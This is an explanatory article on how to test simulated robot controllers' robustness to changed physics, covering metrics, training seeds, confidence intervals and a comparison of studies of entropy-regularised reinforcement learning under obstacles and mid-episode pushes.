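# Measuring how well continuous-control policies withstand changed dynamics: starting states, episode counts and training seeds

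## What does a robustness test of a simulated controller measure?

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more. In continuous control, the actions are real numbers, such as the torques at a robot's joints, rather than choices from a short list. Researchers usually train in a physics simulator because it costs less than training on a real robot and can't damage hardware. The trained controller may later face different physics, for example because a joint has worn, a replacement part is heavier than the original, or somebody bumps the table. To test robustness, the tester changes the simulator's physics to imitate such differences, runs the controller without further training, and records how well it still does the task.

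### An arm, a puck and a goal

In a typical task, a simulated arm pushes a puck across a table to a goal. One standard version is *Pusher*, from the Farama Foundation's Gymnasium library of test environments. The arm has seven joints, and an action is a list of seven torques, each between −2 and 2 newton-metres. The state describes the situation to the controller in 23 numbers: seven joint angles, seven joint velocities, and three coordinates each for the fingertip, the puck and the goal. The policy is the trained controller, a function from states to actions. It can be deterministic, giving one action for each state, or stochastic, giving a probability distribution from which the program draws an action.

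An episode, or rollout, is one run of the policy from a starting state to the end. A *Pusher* episode lasts 100 steps of 0.05 seconds by default and never ends early. The goal never moves. The puck starts at a random point in a rectangle of 30 by 40 centimetres, always more than 17 centimetres from the goal. The arm starts in a fixed posture with tiny random joint velocities.

After every step, the simulator adds up the puck's distance from the goal in metres, half the fingertip's distance from the puck, and a tenth of the sum of the squared torques. The reward is the negative of this total, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Many studies instead use a success rate, the share of episodes in which the policy completes the task. *Pusher* has no built-in definition of success, so a tester has to choose one, such as the puck being within 5 centimetres of the goal at the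 last step.

A failed episode can have the same return as a successful one. In this example, the reward at each step is the negative of the puck's distance from the goal in metres, ignoring travel time. In the failed episode, the puck sits 20 centimetres away for 20 steps and then stops 10 centimetres short for the remaining 80, which gives a return of −4 − 8 = −12. In the successful episode, it sits 20 centimetres away for 60 steps and then lies exactly on the goal for 40, which also gives −12.

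Some papers also discount rewards, shrinking later ones by a constant factor per step. Many algorithms do this internally even when the task has no discount. In that case, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running such experiments, recommends treating the discount as a setting of the algorithm and scoring the policy by the undiscounted sum of rewards.

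The nominal environment is the task as it was during training, and a perturbed environment is the same task with something changed for the test. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, sorts disturbances by whether they affect what the policy observes, the action before it is executed, or the environment itself. Changed dynamics are in the third group. For the arm, they could mean a heavier puck, a slicker table, a barrier on the usual route or a sudden displacement of the puck halfway through. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) tests both the barrier and the displacement on a pushing task.

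### The number that the test estimates

Write π for the policy, d for the disturbance and ρ for the distribution of starting states. The quantity of interest is

J(π, d) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where the starting state comes from ρ, the actions come from π, the next states come from the physics under d, and T is the number of steps. The letter E stands for the expected value, the average over an unlimited number of episodes. Score each episode 1 for success and 0 for failure, in place of the summed rewards, and J becomes a probability of success. With d = 0 it is nominal performance. Apart from a discount factor, this is the expected return that Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, a suite of robustness tests, take as the standard objective.

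The average score over a test of 50 episodes estimates J with some error. J is defined only once the tester has fixed both ρ and d. For example, a policy might always succeed when the puck starts on the left half of the rectangle and always fail when it starts on the right. Its J is about 0.5 if the starts are spread evenly over the rectangle, and either 0 or 1 if every episode starts from the same spot. The symbol d specifies how far the puck jumps, in which direction and at which step. If the direction is random, J also averages over directions.

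### Average, worst case and drop

Testers usually measure J at several disturbances and then summarize the results. Three summaries are common. The average is the mean of J over the disturbances, weighted as the tester chooses. The worst case is the lowest J in the set. The drop is nominal performance minus performance under disturbance, either at one d or averaged over several.

Here are the success rates, in percent, of three invented policies for the pushing arm when the puck jumps by 0, 5, 10 or 15 centimetres mid-episode. The average and worst case cover the three non-zero jumps, and the drop is the nominal (0 cm) rate minus that average.

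| Policy | 0 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm | 15 cm | Average | Worst case | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 93 | 87 | 30 | **70** | 30 | 28 |
| B | 75 | 66 | 60 | 54 | 60 | **54** | 15 |
| C | 42 | 42 | 40 | 38 | 40 | 38 | **2** |

A different policy comes first under each summary, and the order of any two policies reverses under at least one of them. Policy C has the smallest drop because its nominal score was already low. An arm that never touches the puck would have a drop of zero, so a drop needs to be reported with the nominal score. The worst case here depends on a single column, the 15-centimetre jump. Without that column, A's worst case is 87 and B's is 60, so the choice of the largest disturbance determines which of the two looks more robust.

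Such reversals occur in real experiments. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, divided the range of each physical parameter into ten equally spaced values, ran 30 episodes at every grid point, and reported the mean and minimum of the grid-point averages. They compared domain randomisation, which draws new physics at random for each training episode, with their own method, M2TD3, which trains against the worst physics it can find. On a four-legged walking robot with two varied parameters, M2TD3 had the better worst-case return, 4,130 against 1,640, but the lower average, 5,440 against 6,320. They trained ten policies per method, and the standard errors (a measure of uncertainty defined below) were at most 130, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap. Training for the worst case does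 not guarantee a better worst-case return, since on the Small HalfCheetah 1 task domain randomisation had the higher worst case as well as the higher average.

Zouitine and colleagues found a more extreme example in RARL, a method that trains the policy against an adversary applying forces to the robot. On a scale where ordinary training scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1, RARL improved on ordinary training in the worst case, with a score of 0.33, but did worse on average, with −0.30 over five tasks. However, results varied widely between training runs, and they warn that this rules out statistical conclusions in many of the environments.

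Theory gives no useful lower bound on the worst-case performance of an ordinary policy. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) describes a constructed problem with only two possible sets of dynamics, in which the best policy for the nominal dynamics does as badly in the worst case, up to a constant factor, as an arbitrary policy. The example proves that such problems exist, but how often real tasks behave this way has to be measured.

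"Worst case" here means the average score over starting states under the worst disturbance. A policy that fails when started from one corner of the rectangle can therefore still have a fairly good worst-case score. To measure bad episodes themselves, *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) uses conditional value at risk, the mean score within a chosen bottom fraction of episodes, such as the lowest 5%.

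### One trained policy or a way of training

So far π has been one particular trained policy. Most papers are meant to support a claim about a method, such as that adding an adversary, or a reward for randomness, produces more robust policies. That claim is about the average of J(π, d) over all the policies the method could produce. Training the same network on the same task with another random seed gives another policy, sometimes a much worse one.

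Patterson and colleagues compare a trained policy to one rat in a maze, and the algorithm with its settings to the rat's subspecies. Timing one rat, however many times it runs, isn't enough to describe the subspecies. Likewise, a million test episodes of a single policy give an almost exact estimate of its J but provide only one sample of the method. That is enough for someone who intends to install that very policy, but recommending the method requires several training seeds.

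Even the mean over seeds can give a wrong impression of how individual policies perform. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 policies with DQN, a widely used algorithm, on a task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. The mean return was about −425, but the typical policy scored about −450 and a smaller group scored about −250.

A few training seeds may also not be enough to rank methods. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, includes results for 20 seeds on each of eight environments. With only three of those seeds, the methods' uncertainty bands overlapped through most of training, so their ranking was unclear.

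### Where the randomness comes from

Five sources of chance can move the score of the pushing arm:

- The training seed fixes the network's initial weights and the random choices made during learning, and so determines which policy comes out.
- The starting state varies with the puck's first position and the arm's small initial velocities.
- The disturbance draw decides, for example, whether the puck jumps left or right.
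- Sampled actions add chance whenever the policy is stochastic. They disappear if the tester always uses the most probable action.
- Simulator noise is any randomness in the simulated motion, sensors or motors. Many simulators have none unless a tester adds it.

*Beyond Expected Return* (2023) divides the noise more finely, listing observations, actions, rewards and the policy's own parameters separately. For planning a test, the most important distinction is between the training seed, which acts once per policy, and the other sources of noise, which act anew in each test episode and are controlled by an evaluation seed. *Let's Play Again* (2019) examined the second kind of variation in Atari games, measuring how much one trained network's scores vary, at a time when most attention went to differences between training seeds.

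If nothing varies between episodes, extra episodes add no information. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an example from a deterministic Atari simulator, where a policy that always takes its top-rated action produces the same run in all 100 attempts. The study avoided this by using 100 different starting states.

The opposite problem arises when one seed controls both training and evaluation. In *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026), each seed sets the network's initial weights, the order of the training data and the randomness of the evaluation. The spread over its five seeds fairly reflects overall variability, but it mixes differences between policies with chance variation in the test episodes. Chan and colleagues suggest separating the two by holding one source constant while varying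 the other.

### Spread and uncertainty

Suppose a method has produced five policies, and long tests put their success rates under a 10-centimetre jump at 60, 70, 75, 80 and 90 percent. The mean is 75 percent. The variance, which measures spread, is the sum of the policies' squared distances from the mean divided by one less than the number of policies, or 500 / 4 = 125. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the original units. It is about 11 percentage points here and describes how far a typical policy lies from the mean.

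The standard error estimates how far the mean is likely to be from its true value. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of policies, 11.2 / √5 = 5 points. If we repeatedly trained new batches of five policies, the batch means would vary by roughly that much. Training more policies shrinks the standard error, but it only makes the estimate of the standard deviation more accurate. With 20 policies and the same standard deviation, the standard error would be 2.5 points.

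A 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. If many people repeated the whole experiment and each computed an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) uses a multiplier of 1.96, which is right for large samples and would give 65 to 85 here. With five policies, the standard deviation is only a rough estimate, and the usual correction, Student's t, raises the multiplier to 2.78 and widens the interval to 61 to 89. Patterson and colleagues give multipliers of 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten.

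These multipliers assume that scores roughly follow a bell curve, but the scores of trained policies often don't. In another of Patterson and colleagues' experiments, about 5% of DQN runs ended very badly. A sample of ten runs misses all of those about 60% of the time, and the interval is then both too high and too narrow. *CRAX* has the same problem. On two of its tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

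## How have policies been tested with added obstacles and mid-episode pushes?

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Entropy regularisation adds an entropy bonus to the training reward so that the policy keeps its actions somewhat random (policy entropy) or spreads its visits over more states (state entropy).

The bonus might help with changed dynamics because a policy that has practised several routes to the goal may still have one left when a tester blocks the usual route. Four studies published between 2020 and 2025 tested this by adding obstacles, and two also disturbed the robot or the object mid-episode. The entropy coefficient sets the weight of the bonus relative to the task reward.

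### Five policies with a trial run each

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, trained one network to behave as five different policies. The network receives the state and a label from 1 to 5 that stays fixed for the whole episode. A second network predicts the label from the states visited, and the policy earns a bonus when the label is easy to predict. This leads the five policies to take different routes. The bonus applies only when the return is within 10% of what ordinary training achieved, so a policy can't earn it just by behaving differently. The method, SMERL, builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that already rewards policy entropy.

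They tested three simulated robots. A cheetah had to reach a goal 3 units away within 500 steps, and a walker and a hopper had to run at a target speed for 200 steps. There were three kinds of disturbance:

- an obstacle on the path, with a height between 0 and 0.6
- a force on one joint from step 10 to step 15, up to 1,900 for the cheetah and 190 for the other two
- a failure of some of the motors from step 10, lasting up to 100 steps.

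The robot started every episode at the same position, and the test program used the policy's mean action instead of sampling one at random. Little could therefore vary between episodes of the same policy under the same disturbance.

In each perturbed environment, they ran all five policies once, picked the one with the highest return, ran it five more times and averaged those five returns. The new runs matter because the highest of five single-run returns tends to overstate that policy's average return. They repeated everything with three training seeds and drew bands of half a standard deviation on each side of the mean, which are about a fifth as wide as a 95% confidence interval from three seeds.

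SMERL matched or beat SAC for every robot and every kind of disturbance. The comparison with a single SAC policy is uneven, since SMERL gets five attempts in the perturbed environment before scoring starts. Kumar and colleagues therefore also trained SAC with five labels and gave it the same trial runs. This version beat the single SAC policy everywhere except on the cheetah's obstacle course, so some of SMERL's advantage over a single policy probably comes from having several policies to choose from. SMERL still matched or beat the five-label version. However, adding the diversity bonus to the task reward at all times worked better than SMERL for the walker with failed motors, and somewhat better for the walker with an obstacle.

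They also tested RARL, the adversarial method from the previous section. It withstood forces and motor failures better than a single SAC policy but did worse with an obstacle in the way. RARL's adversary had applied forces to the torso and feet during training, so the force test closely resembled the policy's training, unlike the obstacle test.

For one training seed, Kumar and colleagues list the return of each of the five SMERL policies. These are the cheetah's returns by force, with the best policy in bold:

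| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86.3 | −87.2 | −133.1 | −77.0 | **−72.3** |
| 100 | −88.9 | −92.8 | −87.5 | −107.8 | **−83.8** |
| 300 | **−222.7** | −357.0 | −397.9 | −1,238.7 | −424.1 |
| 500 | −868.9 | −528.3 | **−283.7** | −1,196.3 | −669.5 |
| 700 | −1,046.6 | −951.5 | **−769.7** | −1,758.8 | −913.9 |
| 900 | −1,249.3 | **−1,238.3** | −1,425.1 | −1,264.4 | −1,282.5 |

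The reward at each step is the negative of the distance to the goal, so a cheetah that never moved would score about −1,500. All five policies do little better than that at a force of 900, so the choice of policy hardly matters there. It matters most at 300 and 500. Policy 5 is the best without a force, but at 300 its reward drops almost twice as much as policy 1's. Policy 3 is the worst without a force and the best at 500 and 700.

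The hopper is an even clearer example. Its policy 1 has the highest return of the five at every force up to 50, then the lowest at 70 and 90. At 90 it scores 191, while three of the others score above 600. Choosing by nominal return would therefore have selected the policy that performs worst under strong pushes.

Some of the entries are hard to explain. The cheetah's policy 3 improves from −133.1 to −87.5 when a force of 100 is added, and the walker's policy 4 scores 243 at a force of 30 but 656 at 50. A push might help a stride, or these could be chance results from very few episodes. Kumar and colleagues don't state how many episodes each entry averages, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

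Another weakness of the cheetah obstacle test is that SMERL and RARL were both tuned on an obstacle of height 0.2. SMERL's two main settings were chosen by training with one seed and scoring the result on that obstacle. The test therefore shows how well these methods do after some tuning on that type of disturbance, which is easier than handling one they weren't tuned on. The force and motor tests don't have this problem.

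### Three blocks in front of the puck

SMERL needs a trial period and several policies. Eysenbach and Levine studied whether a single policy trained with ordinary policy entropy is already robust. They proved that such training, applied to a suitably pessimistic version of the reward, maximises a lower bound on the worst-case return over a set of altered dynamics. By their definition of size, this set is at least as large as the policy's entropy. This leads to the testable prediction that a policy trained with a larger entropy coefficient should withstand larger disturbances.

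Their obstacle test used the *Pusher* task described earlier. They trained without obstacles, then placed three blocks, each 3 centimetres wide, between the puck and the goal. The blocks' centres are at (0.32, −0.20), (0.35, −0.23) and (0.38, −0.26) in metres, so they touch at the corners and form a diagonal wall about 13 centimetres long. They then tested each method for 100 episodes of 100 steps. The entropy-regularised policy often pushed the puck around the wall, while the policy from standard training almost always ran into it.

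All 100 episodes began in the same state "to decrease the variance in the results". This also kept the wall on the puck's route. In the standard task, the puck's starting place varies, and a straight push from some places might miss such a short wall. The result is therefore an estimate for one starting state, not for the whole task.

With a fixed start, the 100 episodes also provide more information about the policy that draws its actions at random than about the standard one. The random policy can take a different route each time, so 100 episodes estimate the share of its routes that get past the wall. The standard policy is nearly deterministic and pushes the puck along nearly the same line every time, so its 100 episodes contain little more information than one. If that line had happened to pass the end of the wall, the standard policy would have succeeded almost every time. Measuring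 how often standard training produces such a line requires training more policies, and the text doesn't give the number of training seeds for this test.

It is also unclear which algorithm trained the standard policy. In the main text, Eysenbach and Levine say it was TD3, which has no entropy bonus. In the appendix, they write that they used the same SAC code for both policies and changed only the entropy coefficient, from 0.01 to 0.00001. If the appendix is right, the two methods were meant to differ only in entropy, but if the standard policy was trained with TD3, other differences between the algorithms could have contributed to the result.

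A similar discrepancy affects their test with a robot arm that presses a button. According to the main text, they moved the box that holds the button, but according to the appendix, they altered the observations so that the button appeared to be somewhere else. Moving the box gives the policy a new target to reach, whereas altering the observations gives it false information about an unchanged target. Under the classification by Gu and colleagues from the previous section, the latter isn't a change of dynamics. The entropy-regularised policy again did better, but the test covered only 10 episodes, and the text again gives no seed count.

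### A puck that jumps and a hole that moves

To test a disturbance in the middle of an episode, Eysenbach and Levine removed the wall and, at step 20, moved the puck a set distance in a direction drawn at random from the full circle. For each policy and each distance, they averaged the reward over 100 episodes of 151 steps. The puck's position changes suddenly, without a force like the one applied to the cheetah's joint.

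The puck test covered several entropy coefficients. All of the policies did well when the puck didn't move, but only the one with the largest coefficient still did well when the puck jumped farther. This agrees with the theorem's prediction and tests it better than the wall does, because the disturbance grows in steps and the coefficient varies while the method stays the same. The text doesn't give the number of training seeds here either. With one policy per coefficient, a lucky training run could produce the same pattern. The text also doesn't specify whether this test used the fixed start from the wall test.

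In a third experiment, an arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search program looked for the displacement of the hole that hurt each policy most. Both policies succeeded nearly every time when the program could move the hole only slightly. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the entropy-regularised policy still succeeded, and beyond that both failed. Because the advantage appeared only in this narrow range, a test with just one small or one large displacement would have missed it. Eysenbach and Levine don't give the number of episodes behind each success rate, the number of seeds or the length of the search.

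In their best-documented test, they changed the masses of three walking or running robots. They ran 30 episodes per policy with five training seeds and reported the standard deviation across seeds. They compared SAC with a large entropy coefficient to PR-MDP and NR-MDP, two methods that train a policy against an adversary, and found that SAC was at least competitive with both.

They also checked whether the adversarial methods had lost because of outdated components, by giving them wider networks, a second value estimate or more exploration noise. Most of the changes made little difference, but on the hopper, PR-MDP with wider networks became the best method for heavy bodies, so the ranking for at least one robot depended on network width.

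### An L-shaped obstacle and two uses of entropy

Adding noise to a standard policy is a much simpler way to get varied routes. Eysenbach and Levine tried it in a two-dimensional navigation task, in which the agent crosses an arena and is penalized for entering certain zones. At test time they added an L-shaped obstacle, which the standard policy always hit. With random noise added to its actions, the standard policy could get past, but the noise also drove it into the penalty zones. The SAC policy had learned to act precisely near the zones and more randomly after passing them, and it often got around the obstacle without being penalized.

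Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, built a similar arena to find out which part of SAC is responsible. SAC uses entropy in two places. When it updates the policy, it favours a wider spread of actions in the current state. When it estimates a state's value, it also counts the policy's future entropy, so the policy learns to reach states where acting randomly does little harm. Their variant, SACLite, drops this second use, which they call the entropy reward, and keeps the first.

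The arena measures 8 by 8. The agent starts in the top-left corner and has 50 steps to reach the goal near the bottom-right corner. SAC and SACLite were both trained without the obstacle. It was then added, and each trained policy was run for 500 episodes, with actions sampled from its action distribution. The average return was 9.46 for SAC and 9.68 for SACLite, against a best possible return of about 10.3.

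The reward at each step is the reduction in the agent's distance to the goal, minus 1 for each entry into a penalty zone. Over an episode, these reductions sum to the starting distance minus the final distance, so a detour doesn't lower the return if the agent reaches the goal in time. SAC's average shortfall of about 0.8 could mean that the agent ended every episode slightly short of the goal, or that in one episode in ten it got stuck behind the obstacle, 8 units from the goal. Reporting the success rate alongside the average return would distinguish these cases.

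The text gives neither an interval nor a standard deviation for the obstacle test, so the gap of 0.22 between the methods could be due to chance. If the returns of single episodes have a standard deviation s, the standard error of the difference between two averages of 500 episodes is s × √(2/500), or about 0.063s. The gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors if s is below about 1.8. An s that small is plausible for returns that rarely fall far below 10, and it would mean that SACLite's policy really was slightly better than SAC's.

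This calculation applies only to the two policies tested, and two new training runs might reverse such a small gap. Yu and colleagues generally use nine seeds with 95% intervals for their training curves, but they give no seed count in the text for the obstacle test. They claim only that the result calls into question the need for the entropy reward on this task, and they describe the evidence as preliminary. Both methods keep entropy in the policy update, so the test can't show whether a policy trained without any entropy bonus would have done worse.

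### A wall tested with 25 training seeds

In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) placed a wall between the puck and the goal in the pushing-arm task. They argue that rewarding policy entropy mostly varies the actions around a single dominant route, so a large enough obstacle on that route still stops the policy. Rewarding state entropy should lead the policy to use several good routes.

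The experiment compared PPO training with no bonus, with a policy-entropy bonus, and with a state-entropy bonus. Each bonus used the largest coefficient that reduced nominal performance by less than 5%. This rule is sensible because it stops a method from looking robust just by using a stronger bonus that harms performance on the normal task. The state-entropy policies also received some policy entropy to keep training stable, so the experiment compares policy entropy with a mixture of the two.

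An episode counted as a success if the puck finished within 0.1 of the goal. They trained 25 policies per method, each from a different seed, and ran each policy for 200 episodes, for a total of 5,000 test episodes per method. They reported 96% confidence bounds. The 25 seeds provide evidence about the methods that the earlier obstacle tests lack. With the wall in place, state entropy gave a substantially higher success rate than either alternative. As they raised its coefficient, the success rate with the wall rose and then levelled off.

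Whether a state-entropy or policy-entropy bonus worked better also depended on the type of obstacle. Tests in a grid world, a simpler setting with discrete cells and few actions, used the same number of seeds and episodes. State entropy did clearly better when a large wall blocked part of the grid. When small obstacles were scattered evenly instead, both bonuses beat training without one, and policy entropy had a slight advantage.

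Ashlag and colleagues also prove that, for any bonus coefficient and any chosen amount, there is a task where the entropy-regularised policy does worse than the unregularised one by that amount, measured by the average return over its worst episodes. In their proof, the policy chooses between a safe branch and a risky one with almost the same average return, and the bonus makes it take the risky branch about half the time. The success rates in the wall test are averages over all episodes, so they don't measure this kind of risk.

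### Two meanings of "number of rollouts"

Ashlag and colleagues report that the benefit of state entropy is sensitive to the number of rollouts, meaning the size of the batch collected during training. The training program uses this batch to estimate how widely the policy's visits spread across states, which it needs to calculate the state entropy bonus. For testing, they ran 200 episodes per policy.

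With small batches, state entropy could do worse than policy entropy when the wall was in place. At four rollouts per estimate, the confidence interval for state entropy's success rate included policy entropy's average, so state entropy no longer had a clear advantage. Performance without the wall hardly changed with batch size, so the loss of robustness would not have shown up in the nominal score.

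Ashlag and colleagues offer two explanations, the first of which is statistical. Like any standard error, the error of an estimated return halves with four times as many rollouts. Under the simplified conditions they analyse, the error of the state-entropy estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/D), where n is the number of rollouts and D is the number of state features whose spread the program measures. Halving this error takes 2^D times as many rollouts, or 64 times as many for six features. In practice, they reduce D by measuring only some of the features.

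The other explanation is that estimating entropy from a single rollout can make the bonus reward the opposite of what was intended. In a grid two cells high and six cells long, for example, the rollout that visits the most cells winds through the whole grid before reaching the goal, so a policy that always takes this one long path earns the largest bonus. With a larger batch, the bonus also rewards differences between rollouts, so a policy that varies its route can earn more.

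The 100 rollouts that Eysenbach and Levine report for each disturbance size are test episodes. Changing their number affects only how precisely the policy's performance, J(π, d), is estimated, whereas changing the batch size during training produces a different policy with a different J.

### Where the findings agree and where they conflict

In three of the four studies, the policy that could take varied routes did better with an obstacle than the policy that had learned only one. The fourth, by Yu and colleagues, did not make this comparison. Three studies also found that the nominal score is a poor guide to robustness. It did not predict which SMERL policy would do best under a force or which entropy coefficient would do best when the puck jumped, and it did not show the damage from small training batches. These results come from different robots, algorithms and disturbances, so the agreement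 is unlikely to be due to any one protocol.

The main conflict is over policy entropy. Eysenbach and Levine found that it often got the puck around a wall. Ashlag and colleagues found it clearly inferior to state entropy in nearly the same test, and they show an example in which it fails badly. Strictly speaking, both can be right, since a policy can often succeed and still be beaten by a better one. But they give opposite impressions of whether policy entropy is enough, and several differences could explain this:

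- **The wall.** Random variation around one route may get the puck past a 13-centimetre wall and fail at a longer one. Ashlag and colleagues don't give the wall's length in their main text.
- **The strength of the bonus.** When the puck jumped, only the largest coefficient that Eysenbach and Levine tried gave much protection. The 5% rule may have kept policy entropy below the strength it needed in the later study. Coefficients from SAC and PPO aren't directly comparable, so the published values can't settle this.
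- **The algorithm.** SAC includes the entropy reward, whereas PPO normally uses entropy only in the policy update. The result of Yu and colleagues suggests that this difference needn't matter, but it comes from one small navigation task.
- **The number of policies.** The 25 seeds of the later study make a lucky training run an unlikely explanation for its ranking. For the earlier wall test, one can't rule it out.

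The later study is stronger evidence on how the two kinds of entropy rank, because it compared them directly and used many more documented policies. It doesn't refute the claim that policy entropy is better than no entropy. Finding the cause of the conflict would require training SAC and PPO at several bonus strengths and testing all the policies on both walls.

The results for SMERL seem to support Ashlag and colleagues, since SAC, which rewards policy entropy, lost performance quickly as the obstacles and forces grew. But Kumar and colleagues tested with the mean action, which removes the random variation that carried the puck around the wall in Eysenbach and Levine's test. They report, without giving figures, that using the mean action made no method worse. Their comparison shows that five deliberately different policies with a trial run are better than SAC without its randomness, but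 it is weaker evidence about SAC policies that keep their randomness.

In the table, "not given" means the study's text doesn't state the item. For the starting states in Ashlag and colleagues' study, it means the main text doesn't state them.

| Study | Disturbance | Starting states | Test episodes | Training seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Obstacle, joint force at steps 10–15, or motor failure | Same position every time | 1 trial for each of 5 policies, then 5 runs of the best | 3 | SMERL as good as or better than SAC |
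| Eysenbach and Levine | Three 3 cm blocks before the puck | One fixed state | 100 | Not given | Policy entropy often gets past, standard training almost never |
| Same | Puck moved at step 20 | Not given | 100 per size | Not given | Only the largest coefficient withstands larger jumps |
| Same | Button moved, or made to appear moved | Not given | 10 | Not given | Policy entropy better |
| Same | Changed masses | Not given | 30 | 5 | Large coefficient competitive with adversarial methods |
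| Same | Hole moved to the worst place found | Not given | Not given | Not given | Only policy entropy succeeds at 1.5 and 2 cm |
| Yu and colleagues | L-shaped obstacle | Top-left corner | 500 | Not given | 9.46 with the entropy reward, 9.68 without |
| Ashlag and colleagues | Wall before the puck | Not given | 200 per policy | 25 | State entropy better than policy entropy or no bonus |

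## How should the disturbance be specified?

A tester has to decide what to change, whether the policy can observe the change, when it begins, how long it lasts, and its direction and strength. Published descriptions sometimes leave one of these open. For example, Eysenbach and Levine attribute the puck's jump to "random external forces" in a figure caption, but write in their appendix that they changed its position. A force has to be given in newtons with a duration, and it leaves the puck moving, whereas a displacement is given in centimetres.

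### What changes

The simulator's physics can be written as next state = F(state, action). A heavier puck, a slicker table or an added wall changes F. So does a weak motor, because the same command in the same state now leads to a different next state. If a puck jumps at step 20, F is different for that one step. Gu and colleagues list motor faults separately from changes to the environment. This separation helps to locate a fault, but both change the dynamics for a policy that sends commands and receives states.

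Tests described as changing "mass" can differ. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), who introduced RARL in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, changed only the torso's mass in their walking and running robots. Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, multiplied the mass of every body part by the same factor. They compare this to a change in gravity, but extra mass, unlike stronger gravity, also makes the limbs harder to accelerate.

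Changing a policy's observations does not change F. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) trained policies to control two chaotic systems and added random noise to the policies' observations. They call this a comparison of noisy and noiseless dynamics, but the systems' equations stayed the same. An entropy bonus early in training made the policies more robust in both systems, but in one of them the largest bonus made them less robust again. These results are evidence about noisy sensors and can't be counted for or against robustness to changed physics.

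The two kinds of change can require opposite behaviour. In the button test described earlier, a policy that ignored the button's observed position and always pressed the usual spot would succeed if only the observation were shifted, but would miss if the box itself moved.

### Whether the policy can observe the change

Even a real change of dynamics may not show up in the state the policy receives. In *Pusher*, the state's 23 numbers include the puck's position, so the policy receives the new position one step after a jump. They don't include the puck's mass, and a policy without memory can't infer the mass from how slowly the puck has been moving, though it can keep correcting as the puck falls behind. They don't include a wall either, so the policy has no information about it until the puck stops, and even then the state shows only that the puck isn't moving.

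A test with an unseen wall therefore measures how many of the policy's usual routes stay open. To test whether a policy reacts to obstacles, the tester has to include the obstacle's position in the state and train the policy with obstacles in various places, so that it can learn what the position values mean.

With unseen walls, the result depends largely on where they are placed. Suppose there are three routes to the goal and a wall blocks exactly one of them, so any episode on that route fails. Policy A always takes the first route, while policy B takes the first in 50 percent of episodes, the second in 30 percent and the third in 20 percent.

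| Blocked route | Policy A succeeds | Policy B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 50% |
| Second | 100% | 70% |
| Third | 100% | 80% |
| Average | 67% | 67% |

The averages are equal, and they would be however the policy divided its attempts among the routes. If the policy takes route i with probability pᵢ and each of k routes is equally likely to be blocked, the average success rate is the mean of 1 − pᵢ, which is always 1 − 1/k. In this simple model, varied routes improve only the worst case. The wall in Eysenbach and Levine's test stood close to the worst place for a policy that always pushes straight, so their result supports the claim that varied routes help when the direct route is blocked, but not that they help on average when obstacles appear in random places.

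### How long the disturbance lasts

| Duration | Example | What the policy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole episode | Heavier puck, or a wall | Actions or a route that still work |
| One moment | Puck jumps 10 cm at step 20 | Recovery from an unfamiliar state |
| Every step | Random force on the fingertip | Steady correction while the task goes on |

Success under one kind of disturbance doesn't necessarily carry over to another. A policy might cope with small random forces throughout an episode because they never take it far from familiar states, but fail after one large jump. Another policy might recover from the jump but never get a puck to the goal if the puck is so heavy that the policy's usual torques barely move it.

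In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) compared disturbances of several durations on the same task, in which a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright. They disturbed the observation, the force on the cart, or the pole, by tapping its top. Each disturbance was random noise at every step, a constant offset starting two steps into the episode, an impulse lasting two steps, or one of two repeating waves. They tested PPO, SAC, RARL and RAP, a version of RARL with several adversaries.

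They expected the impulse to do less harm than the constant offset because it soon ends. But when the impulse was a force on the cart or a tap on the pole, returns collapsed just as much, because a pole that has tipped too far can't recover even after the force stops. A brief impulse in the observations had little effect even at very high values, while waves that disturbed the observations throughout the episode quickly made all four methods fail.

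The ranking of methods also changed with the duration of the disturbance. RAP did best against random noise in the force on the cart, but the other three methods withstood larger impulses on the cart. When the disturbance acted on the pole, RARL did slightly better than the others against the constant offset, and PPO was the most robust to the impulse. Some of these gaps are small, but they are reason enough to state the duration when claiming that one method is more robust than another.

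### Direction, size and units

A disturbance in a random direction can help the policy. Suppose the puck is 20 centimetres from the goal and jumps 10 centimetres in a random direction. By the law of cosines, the jump brings the puck closer to the goal if it is within about 75 degrees of the goal's direction, as 42% of directions are. An average over all directions therefore combines disturbances that help with disturbances that hurt. If the claim is about recovery from setbacks, the tester can restrict the directions or report the results by direction.

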